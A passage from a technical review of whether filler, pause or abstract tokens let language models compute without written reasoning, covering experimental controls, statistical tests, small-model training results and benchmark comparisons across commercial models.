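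Discarding outputs that contain explicit reasoning can greatly inflate the measured gain from filler. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude models to write out a counting sequence and then answer, Opus 4.5 also wrote explicit reasoning in about 60% of its outputs and Opus 4.6 in about 90%. On nested arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler and 67.4% on the counting outputs that remained after those with reasoning were discarded. In two other set-ups, where it almost never wrote reasoning, it scored 57.0% and 58.3%, so discarding would have roughly doubled the apparent gain.

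Their remedy was to write the start of the model's reply themselves, including the filler and the label "Answer:", and have the model continue from there. The natural next token is then the first digit of the answer, which leaves no room for written reasoning. With Opus 4.5, this cut written reasoning to at most 0.3% of outputs, so almost none have to be discarded and each condition can include the same questions.

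The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let outside users write the start of the reply. Baherwani and colleagues therefore warn that selection may affect their results for these models. The warning matters most for Opus 4.6, which appeared to gain 30 points from filler on nested arithmetic.

When Brauer and colleagues let Kimi K2.5 write its own filler, they also discarded outputs, keeping only the 927 of 1,300 attempts that followed the format. Selection is less of a worry here, because only 1% of attempts contained explicit reasoning, and most of the rejected ones skipped the dots or had the wrong number of them. Scores were also similar when the experimenters supplied the filler. The model scored 31% without filler and 46% with it, compared with 28.7% without filler and up to 45.8% with it when the model wrote its own.

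Fixing the start of a response could itself change accuracy. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this on open-ended factual questions with the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:". Accuracy changed by less than a point in each of three comparisons. Supplying the correct first token of the answer raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points, and supplying a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15. A fixed start is therefore harmless if it is neutral, contains no part of an answer, and appears in every condition.

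### Filler that breaks the answer format

Filler can also lower a score without making the model worse at the task. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-397B, whose multiplication score collapsed when lists of animals or fruits made it stop giving short answers. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests with ten worked examples, colours and the NATO alphabet were just as harmful, and the repeated word "pause" lowered accuracy by 78.9 points, but Fibonacci numbers and dots raised it by 1.5 and 1.4 points.

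The experimenters then mixed animal names into the Fibonacci numbers. Whenever animal names made up a quarter or more of the filler, the outputs grew so long that the server timed out. The score mostly measured whether the model still gave a short answer, so it is not evidence that animal names prevent multiplication while Fibonacci numbers allow it.

Format errors can also make filler look helpful. If a model often breaks the format without filler, a filler that happens to restore it will produce a gain unrelated to extra computation. Researchers should therefore count format failures separately from wrong answers in every condition. Jang and colleagues avoided the problem on multiple-choice questions by comparing only the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, so a long output could not count as an error.

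All conditions also have to run on the same installation of the model. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on the multiplication problems when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves, but 99.3% on the same problems through an outside provider. That difference is about as large as Opus 4.5's gain from filler.

### Counting gains and losses on the same questions

A gain may also be luck. The best protection is to ask exactly the same questions in both conditions and look at the answers that changed. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right without filler and 660 with it. The net gain of 60 could come about in very different ways:

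| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few answers change | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Many answers change | 330 | 270 | 60 | 6 |

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the questions whose result stayed the same. If filler made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

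(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 60² / 120 = 30 in the first case and 60² / 600 = 6 in the second. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, reach 6 or more about 1.4% of the time, and reach 30 or more about 4 times in 100 million. Similarly, getting 90 heads in 120 tosses of a fair coin is far more surprising than 330 in 600, although both are 30 above the expected number.

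An unpaired test uses only the totals of 600 and 660, so it can't tell these cases apart. This matters because a model tends to get the same questions right with and without filler. Greenblatt used a paired t-test, which compares results question by question, on Opus 4.5's change from 45.2% to 51.0%. It gave a probability of about 4 in 10 million that chance alone would produce a change that large. An unpaired test on the same percentages gives about 1.3%.

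Reporting losses along with gains also helps. Brauer and colleagues report that adding counting filler changed 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers on the tungsten-type questions from wrong to right, with a McNemar p-value of about 0.0005. That p-value implies that roughly 80 answers changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of only about 50. A small disturbance can tip some answers in either direction, so the 135 gains should not all be credited to hidden computation.

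Baherwani and colleagues give Opus 4.5's multiplication score without filler as 71.8% ± 1.4 and describe such margins as 95% confidence intervals. For 1,000 questions, however, 1.4 points is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about ±2.8. The 8.9-point gain with filler is still well beyond chance, but several of the smaller differences between fillers may not be.

### What each control removes

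| Control | Rival explanation removed | Rival explanation left |
|---|---|---|
| Same filler for every question | The filler contains information about the question | The filler changes the model's general behaviour |
| Lengths matched in the model's own tokens | One text helps more only because it is longer | The kind of token matters, or whether the model wrote it |
| Same worked examples in every condition | Better or more numerous examples | Filler inside the examples acts as a cue |
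| Several kinds of filler | A quirk of one token | A prompt effect common to all long fillers; a lucky best result |
| Filler before as well as after the question | The mere presence of filler in the prompt | A prompt effect that occurs only close to the answer |
| Hint without filler, and filler without hint | The announcement of extra space | The filler itself acts as a cue |
| Fixed start of the answer | Written reasoning, and the bias from discarding it | Long outputs after the fixed start |
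| Separate count of format failures | A broken or repaired answer format | Changes in behaviour that leave the format intact |
| Paired test on the same questions | Chance | Any prompt effect that raises accuracy consistently |

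## Experiments that train models to use blank tokens

Even if weights exist that would let a transformer compute on blank tokens, training may never find them. Pfau and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that training can find them, using small models trained from scratch on two number puzzles. These models have no chat style or reasoning habits that a row of dots could trigger, so a prompt effect is a much less likely explanation here than with a large commercial model.

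### Three items that sum to zero

The main puzzle is 3SUM, described earlier, which involves finding three items in a list that add up to zero. Here, each item is a short string of digits, and three items count as adding up to zero if the digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 273, 518 and 329 qualify because their first digits add up to 10, their second digits to 10 and their third digits to 20.

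A list of 12 items contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. With 66 dots, the model can give each pair its own dot:

1. In one layer, the dot for 273 and 518 reads both items and stores their sum, 781.
2. In the next layer, the same dot searches the list for the one item that would bring this sum to zero, which is 329.
3. In a later layer, the answer position checks whether any dot has found a match.

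Each dot checks its pair against the ten other items, for a total of 660 checks across all the dots, which covers every triple three times. Without dots, the model has to fit the same work into the positions of the list items.

Pfau and colleagues trained a scaled-down Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on 10 million puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. The version with dots trained on two kinds of sequences. Half had dots between the list and the answer, and the other half had a worked solution there that listed the sums of the pairs in a fixed order. The version without dots trained only on direct answers, but it went through the data 25 times instead of five.

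With six items in the list, the model could learn the puzzle with or without dots. With 12 items of three digits each, it got 100% right with dots and 66% without, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random. The gap grew with the length of the list, as the computation explanation predicts, since dots should help only when the model can't manage without them. Longer items had a similar effect. With eight items, a gap appeared only once each item had six digits, but with ten items, three digits were enough.

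They also checked how many dots the model needed. They took a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% at roughly 110, about 60% of the original number. A list of 14 items has 91 pairs, so we would expect accuracy to level off at about this point if each dot handled one pair, whereas a general cue would probably need fewer dots to take effect.

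The last layer was retrained each time, so in principle it could have needed many dots even if solving the problem did not. As a control, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test on an easier version, with ten items of one digit each, that the model could solve without dots. On this version, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy.

### Counting pairs after a shift

In the other puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of items that add up to zero. This would be easy for a transformer, so Pfau and colleagues first disguised the items by shifting their digits in one of ten ways. Only a code at the end of the list identifies the shift, so the model can't add up the pairs as it reads.

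| Text before the answer | Best accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
| Worked solution (the restored items) | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 63% |

Filler therefore recovered about 90% of the benefit of the worked solution. But these results are the best of five runs, and results varied a lot between runs. The filler also alternated dots with copies of the disguised items, so it was not blank in the sense used so far. The copies add no information, but they put the items after the code, where the model can restore them one by one. The 3SUM result is cleaner evidence because its filler was only dots.

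The models that used filler on the first puzzle had also seen worked solutions in training, which might have taught them the puzzle regardless of filler. The second puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, helps address this objection. Pfau and colleagues gave a model without filler the same kind of mixed training, and it did worse than a model trained only on direct answers.

### Why the models needed worked solutions

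On 3SUM, the dots were useless unless the training data also contained the right kind of worked solution.

| Training sequences | Test format | Items in the list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | Direct answer | 12 | 66% |
| Half dots, half parallel solutions | Dots | 12 | 100% |
| Dots only | Dots | 14 | About 71% |
| Half dots, half case-by-case solutions | Dots | 12 and 14 | No better than direct answers |

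If a model trains only on dots, the correct token after a dot is nearly always another dot, so the training signal about what to compute at those positions comes from a single "True" or "False" at the end. A parallel solution gives the model a separate target for each pair, such as the sum 781 for the first pair. That sum depends only on the list, not on earlier steps in the solution, so the model can compute it the same way when a dot replaces it in the text.

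The case-by-case solutions look more like human working. They add the first digits of a triple and go on to the next digit only if the sum is zero. Later entries therefore depend on earlier ones, and the same check can appear at a different place in each solution. A model trained on these solutions learns to read its earlier results from the text, which a row of dots doesn't contain. Eight of nine training runs ended no better than direct answering. The ninth, on lists of ten items, scored above 95%, but the model still got 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it can't have relied on them much.

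Pfau and colleagues, like London and Kanade, concluded that ordinary text does little to teach language models to use filler. They also doubted that adding whole numbers was complex enough for filler to help large models. That now looks too pessimistic, because DeepSeek V3 gained a few points from dots when adding atomic numbers.

### Replacing written steps with padding

A trainer can start with full solutions and gradually remove them, instead of mixing worked solutions with dots. Researchers call this internalising the chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it works for one problem.

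The problem is a harder form of parity. The input has n bits, of which a secret set of k count, and the model must learn from examples to tell whether the number of 1s among those k is odd or even. In the experiment, n was 30 and k was 16, which allows about 145 million possible sets. Training on only inputs and final answers gives the model almost no information about which bits matter, because a guess at the set that is wrong about even one bit predicts the answer no better than chance. Earlier work had shown that gradient-based training from final answers alone essentially fails on this problem unless the number of examples or training steps grows faster than any polynomial in n.

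For 16 secret bits, the written steps give the parity of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16. Huang and colleagues trained the model in four stages. The first stage included all the steps. The second replaced the results for the eight pairs with zeros, the third also replaced those for the four groups of four, and the fourth also replaced those for the two groups of eight. After each replacement, the error jumped and quickly fell back. By the end, the model received only the input bits and padding, and it answered 100% of the validation examples correctly. At each padding position, attention was concentrated on the two results that the position had to combine.

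The general theorem requires log₂ k stages and log₂ k layers, with slightly more than n² examples per stage. Each layer handles one level of pairing, so padding does not replace layers here either.

The proof depends on a model built around this problem. Fixed gates decide which layer updates which positions, a special mask stops positions from reading anything at their own level or above, and the part of each layer that combines two bits is set in advance. Training also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after each step. So the model has to learn which positions to connect, but not how to break up the problem or where to store the results. The theorem doesn't show that the padding is necessary. The original method, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds no padding, so the text gets shorter as the steps are removed.

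### Pause tokens in ordinary language training

Goyal and colleagues gave their models much less guidance, adding pause tokens to ordinary web text without worked solutions to show what to compute at them. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, a tenth of them pauses inserted at random. The training loss excluded predictions of the pauses. They also trained a standard model on the same total number of tokens, so its training data included more real text.

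They then fine-tuned the models separately on nine tasks, either without pauses or with 10 or 50 after the question. They compared models that had pauses in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither to see when training needed to include them. The table gives the larger model's scores, using the better result where both pause counts were tried. "Fine-tuning" in the table also covers the final test, which used the same number of pauses.

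| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| WebQuestions (factual recall) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
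| CoQA (conversational questions) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved performance on eight of the nine tasks, but the gains were large only on SQuAD and CommonsenseQA. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about the size of the variation between fine-tuning runs. The five runs for each result differed only in their fine-tuning, so that variation doesn't include chance differences from pretraining. Using pauses only in fine-tuning produced small gains and worsened performance on two tasks. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short period of fine-tuning can't undo this bias.

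The "pretraining only" column helps separate the effect of extra computation from that of better training. On PhysicalIQA, nearly the whole gain remained when the model answered without pauses, so it must have come from the weights. On SQuAD, only two of the 19.5 points remained. The rest required pauses during fine-tuning and testing, which fits the idea that the model did useful computation during the pauses. Goyal and colleagues suggest that extra positions allow attention to pick out more parts of the passage. They estimate that ten pauses after a 100-token prompt require about as much computation as two more layers in this 24-layer model, and they doubt that two layers would have helped as much.

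They also put the pauses before the question. The SQuAD score fell from 55.9 to 44.0, but the CommonsenseQA score barely changed, from 34.8 to 34.5. The CommonsenseQA result doesn't establish a prompt effect, because these models could attend in both directions within the prompt during fine-tuning and testing, so even pauses at the start had access to the question.

The best number of pauses depended on the task. Scores on GSM8K were highest with 10 pauses and fell back to about the standard score with 50, while scores on SQuAD were better with 50. A model fine-tuned with 10 pauses still worked well with anything from 5 to 25, but its performance dropped drastically when all the pauses were removed. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) trains the model to signal "don't know" when it needs more pauses, so the number doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

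The smaller model gained on six tasks but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that it has too few parameters to do many different things at the extra positions, though one might have expected a small model to need those positions more.

### Pauses can change the training itself

Models trained with and without pauses end up with different weights, which complicates comparing them in a way that prompting experiments avoid. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models learned a path-finding task faster with pauses after the prompt, and faster still with more pauses. If training stops before both models' accuracy has levelled off, faster learning alone can produce a gap between them.

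Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, argue that pauses also help a model retain what it has already learned. They trained a small transformer on one rule for continuing number sequences, then on a second rule, this time either with a pause after every number or with none. Both versions learned the new rule equally well, but prediction error on the old rule rose to about 6 without pauses and only about 1.5 with them.

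They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weights model, on maths and code with the same number of pauses in different places.

| Where the pauses stood in training | Maths average | Code average |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Between the prompt and the response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random places in the response | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |

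Adding pauses after the prompt, as Goyal and colleagues did in fine-tuning, slightly lowered the maths score. Adding them between steps raised both scores, but only when the training loss excluded the model's predictions of the pauses. This suggests that the way pauses redirect the training signal matters more here than the number of extra positions.

In a further experiment with reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues inserted pauses only when calculating the weight updates, not when the model wrote its practice answers. Average accuracy was still 1.3 points higher than with ordinary training for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are small, but extra computation while answering can't explain them. A similar training effect may account for part of the smaller gains in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. It is a less natural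 explanation for the SQuAD result, because adding pauses at fine-tuning did little there for a model that had been pretrained without them.

### Attempts to teach a large model

Repeating a model's pretraining with pauses is expensive, so teaching an existing model to use filler would be far more practical. Baherwani and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3-235B, which benefits from filler only in some settings, and neither worked.

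They first used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model could write any filler before answering a four-digit multiplication problem, and it received a reward only for the correct product. Training applied the reward directly to the answer tokens only. After 114 training steps, accuracy without filler or worked examples had risen from 42.0% to 66.5%, so the model had become better at multiplying.

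The model had not become better at using filler. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% after random numbers supplied in the prompt, and 73.30% after random numbers it wrote itself. Neither gain is statistically significant. The uncertainty is about 0.6 points, so the test could have missed a gain of one point but not one of several points.

Training did change which fillers the model wrote. Within about 30 steps, it was writing mainly colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. But the NATO alphabet, which had raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training, lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards. Counting and dots helped the trained model most, with gains of about two points. A model's frequent use of a filler is therefore poor evidence that the filler improves its accuracy.

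The other method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. Baherwani and colleagues collected filler outputs from Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler on these arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen on them. They varied the type of filler, whether the loss covered the filler or just the answer, and whether the data included the problems Opus got wrong. Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and its accuracy rose, but its accuracy also rose without filler. One would expect this, because the training data contain only the dots, and whatever Opus computes at them stays in its internal vectors.

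These failures resemble the dots-only runs on 3SUM, where the model also got feedback on its answers but no indication of what to compute at the extra positions. Baherwani and colleagues did not supply the parallel worked solutions that made the difference for the small models. The reinforcement learning was also brief, with about 117,000 attempts compared with 10 million training puzzles, each seen five times. Rewards for correct answers and imitation of another model's filler were not enough for Qwen3-235B, but the results don't rule out a large model learning the skill.

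### Abstract tokens: blanks or a private code?

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) taught existing models to reason with tokens that mean nothing to a reader in *Thinking Without Words*. They added 64 new "abstract" tokens to the vocabulary, and the model writes up to 128 of them before its answer. The tokens start with random vectors, so at first they carry no more meaning than dots.

To give the abstract tokens a use, the method trains the model on sequences that contain a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so any information the answer uses from the solution has to pass through the abstract tokens. The model then learns to generate abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the strings that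 lead to good answers.

| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Average tokens written or inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Trained with pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, full training | 92.6% | 1,671 |

Abstract tokens scored within two points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth as many tokens. Ramji and colleagues take the pause-token result as further evidence that pauses don't work without pretraining. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pause model had 128 pauses and about 14 tokens of text, while the untrained model it was compared with wrote out its reasoning at length. The pause model's lower score shows that pauses were a poor substitute for written reasoning, but not that they were worse than answering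 directly.

The model chooses a different string of abstract tokens for each question, so they are not filler. Each token has 64 possible values and can hold up to six bits, so 128 tokens could hold up to 768, plenty for intermediate results. The model also writes them one at a time, which allows a longer chain of serial computation than dots in a prompt can provide.

It is harder to establish whether the model uses the tokens as a code. Shuffling each string before the answer lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, although the number and choice of tokens stayed the same. Ramji and colleagues see this as compelling evidence that the order carries meaning. But Brauer and colleagues found that jumbling ordinary filler, which has no content, also lowered accuracy by about ten points. A better test would be to give the model a string it had written for a different question. The model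 also learned to use a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words, but this pattern could arise even if the tokens carried no meaning.

The effect of vocabulary size is better evidence that the abstract tokens act as a code. With a vocabulary of one abstract token, the strings can differ only in length. Scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, rose almost steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, and then declined. If the model needed only the extra positions, a larger vocabulary should have made little difference. The tokens may still serve partly as blanks, because the training passes information through the internal vectors at those positions as well as through the choice of token. The model can work on the question there in ways that the tokens don't record.

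## Tests of filler on existing language models

Ordinary text does little to teach a language model to use filler dots for computation, so there was no strong reason to expect models without special training to do so. Most models tested in 2022 and 2023 did not, but researchers have since found several that do, with gains ranging from a few points to thirty.

### The early null results

Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this helps and tested whether the extra length alone could explain the gain. In the test, the model wrote dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. On GSM8K, Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA scored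 6.5% when it answered directly, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with written reasoning. When the task was to join the last letters of the words in a person's name, the three scores were 5.8%, 7.2% and 77.5%. The larger PaLM 540B also did no better with dots on GSM8K, and on 120 robot-planning requests its score fell from 80.8% with direct answers to 74.2% with dots.

Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation by itself doesn't explain the success of written reasoning. But they used little filler. An equation such as 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters, and at one dot per character, many problems would have had only ten or twenty dots.

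In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested longer filler on a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic. They replaced the model's written reasoning with ellipses, varying the length from zero to that of the longest of 100 solutions it had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on two. But filler had little room to help on most of these tests. Written reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points on seven of the eight, and on the easiest the model already scored 96% without written reasoning. The most informative result is on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and ellipses had no effect.

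In small tests in 2023, filler did not improve the results of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K with two different prompts, but nothing on number sequences. Its results on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to interpret. The gain may have been specific to GSM8K. When Greenblatt tested GPT-4 two years later, filler did not improve its scores, which stayed at about 10% on arithmetic and 17% on competition problems.

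### Newer models on maths problems

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, reported different results from earlier tests. It used two sets of problems. The first consists of 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, though some runs used only 600 of them. One example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2,034, where // means dividing and rounding down.

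The second set is the 907 competition problems described earlier. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Greenblatt avoided better-known contests because Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of their problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

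The prompt contained ten worked examples and an instruction to answer immediately with just a number. The filler was the numbers from 1 to N, placed after the problem. The table gives accuracy in percent for different values of N.

| Model and task | None | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic | 36.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 39.2 | – |
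| Opus 4, arithmetic | 44.0 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 11.0 | – |
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, competition | 35.1 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Opus 4, competition | 37.0 | 41.1 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4.1, competition | 20.2 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.0 |

Counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 nearly ten of the twelve points it eventually gained on arithmetic. Nothing in the proofs suggested that so few filler positions would help so much.

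Greenblatt also compared 17 models with and without a fixed amount of filler, which was counting to 100 for arithmetic and to 300 for the competition problems. Only five gained clearly on arithmetic: Opus 4.5, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 43.2% to 56.8%. Those five and Gemini 3 Pro gained on the competition problems. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the small Claude models gained on neither.

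DeepSeek V3 is a borderline case. Its score did not change significantly on arithmetic (16.7% to 18.0%) and rose slightly on the competition problems (28.2% to 30.4%), with a p-value of 0.03. Among 17 models, we would expect about one such p-value by chance. Greenblatt had also picked the amounts of filler that looked best for Claude models, so untested amounts may have worked better for other models.

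Gemini 3 Pro had the oddest result. With filler, its accuracy rose from 46.1% to 53.3% on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic, a drop far larger than chance could explain. The competition problems came with more filler, so length can't be the cause. Baherwani and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points from counting to 100 on very similar expressions, so counting doesn't generally harm arithmetic in this family of models. The filler may have disrupted the answer format, as it did with Qwen3.5-397B, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell.

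### Facts, equations and code

All of Greenblatt's problems involve calculation, and Greenblatt noted that filler might help only with calculation. Brauer and colleagues tested a wider range of questions on DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Their prompts had five worked examples. The figures with filler are the best results across several filler lengths, which slightly overstates the benefit of filler.

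| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Tungsten's atomic number plus carbon's | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| A letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

The one-fact questions used only facts that the model had answered correctly at least three times out of four when asked alone. Most of the errors without filler must therefore have come from combining the fact with the number. The letter questions involve little or no calculation, so the gain on them is evidence that filler helps with more than arithmetic.

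The equations define five nonsense-named variables, some of which are distractors. For example, if bec = 50 and cad = 2·bec − 21, what is 2·cad − 29? The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. The original version was very hard for Kimi K2, so it was tested on an easier one with smaller multipliers and constants. Every length of filler raised accuracy significantly for both models.

Filler also helped with a longer chain of facts. Brauer and colleagues cite a later experiment by Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three facts in sequence. But even large models don't always benefit. Qwen 3 480B rose from 43% to 47% on the letter questions but gained nothing on addition.

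Training a model to reason in writing doesn't seem to stop filler from helping. Kimi K2.5 was trained this way, and when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning, filler raised its score on the two-fact questions from 39% to 48%. On the equations, it gained about as much from filler it wrote itself as from filler in the prompt. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly and 80.7% when the experimenters supplied the repeated word. On nested arithmetic, the scores were 53.5% and 52.5%. These differences are within the margin of error, as one would expect if writing a blank token stores no intermediate result.

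Baherwani and colleagues added a code task in which the model counts the distinct variables that receive a value in a short program. All 17 of their fillers raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy. Most of the other models were already too good at this task to show a gain.

Another experiment tested whether filler helps a model follow a second instruction. Opus 4.5 was told to answer multiplication questions as usual, but to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It followed this rule on 33.5% of the odd-product questions without filler and on 44.5% after counting to 100, without a notable loss of accuracy on the other questions. On two harder rules about remainders, filler improved compliance by only about one percentage point. The odd-number rule requires very little computation, because a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit.

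Qwen3-235B went from never following the odd-number rule to following it 98.8% of the time, but its multiplication accuracy on the remaining questions dropped substantially. This looks more like a change in how the model applied its instructions than extra capacity to do two tasks at once.

### Does the kind of filler matter?

Opus 4.5 gained about the same from counting, dots and mock Latin on the competition problems. DeepSeek V3 did about equally well with dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet, as long as the numbers and letters were in order. Baherwani and colleagues found that the choice of filler made a large difference to Qwen3-235B, which seems to contradict these results. Their 17 fillers included number sequences such as primes and digits of pi, lists of words such as animals and US states, and strings of random characters.

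The number of worked examples explains much of the conflict. With no examples in the prompt, the changes in Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points across the 17 fillers, depending on the filler's length. With ten examples, it was only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Greenblatt used ten examples and Brauer and colleagues used five, each with filler in it, so their finding that ordinary fillers work about equally well is to be expected.

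Adding ten examples also reversed the ranking of the fillers. Random numbers and digits of pi did the most harm without examples but were among the most helpful fillers with ten. Counting, by contrast, raised accuracy in one run from 57.3% to 60.9% without examples and lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten.

Baherwani and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the combination of the filler and the text before it. Extra computation alone can't explain this reversal, because fillers of equal length add the same number of positions. But the differences behind the ranking with ten examples are small, and some of the ranking may be noise. In the same run as the counting result, digits of pi scored 69.8%, half a point lower than no filler, although they should have been one of the better choices.

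Models also differ in how much the filler's content affects them. With ten examples, nearly every filler helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, while lists of words broke Qwen3.5-397B's answer format. Even for Opus 4.5, the best filler depended on the task. Random characters helped with nested arithmetic but not with multiplication.

### When there is too much filler

Adding more filler eventually stops helping and can lower accuracy. On the competition problems, Opus 4's accuracy peaked at 44.0% when it counted to 300 and fell to 40.6% at 3,000. GPT-4.1 gained nothing on arithmetic from shorter filler and lost nearly five points at 1,000. Brauer and colleagues also saw accuracy level off and then decline at very long filler lengths.

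Jang and colleagues tested much longer filler, adding up to 8,192 spaces before the "Answer:" label, on models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Spaces added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| 512 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| 1,024 | 64.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| 2,048 | 32.5 | 78.2 | 45.9 |
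| 4,096 | 27.5 | 48.7 | 27.3 |
| 8,192 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 17.2 |

The models had not reached their context limits, since the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model accept about 131,000 tokens. Jang and colleagues point out that long runs of one repeated token are rare in training data, so the models have had little training on how to handle them. This may be why counting is less likely to lower scores. After counting to 3,000, Opus 4.5 still scored five points higher than when it answered directly, although it is also a much stronger model.

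These declines show that extra positions can hurt performance, though they don't refute the computation explanation. Goyal and colleagues had worried that blank tokens might drown out the useful ones, and the collapse to guessing is consistent with that.

### Why a model gains on one task and not on another

The six main studies differ in almost every respect, including the models, the tasks and the prompts.

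| Study | Models | Tasks | Worked examples | Change with filler, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA 137B, PaLM 540B | Word problems, common sense, letter and coin puzzles | Usually 8 | About zero on most tasks |
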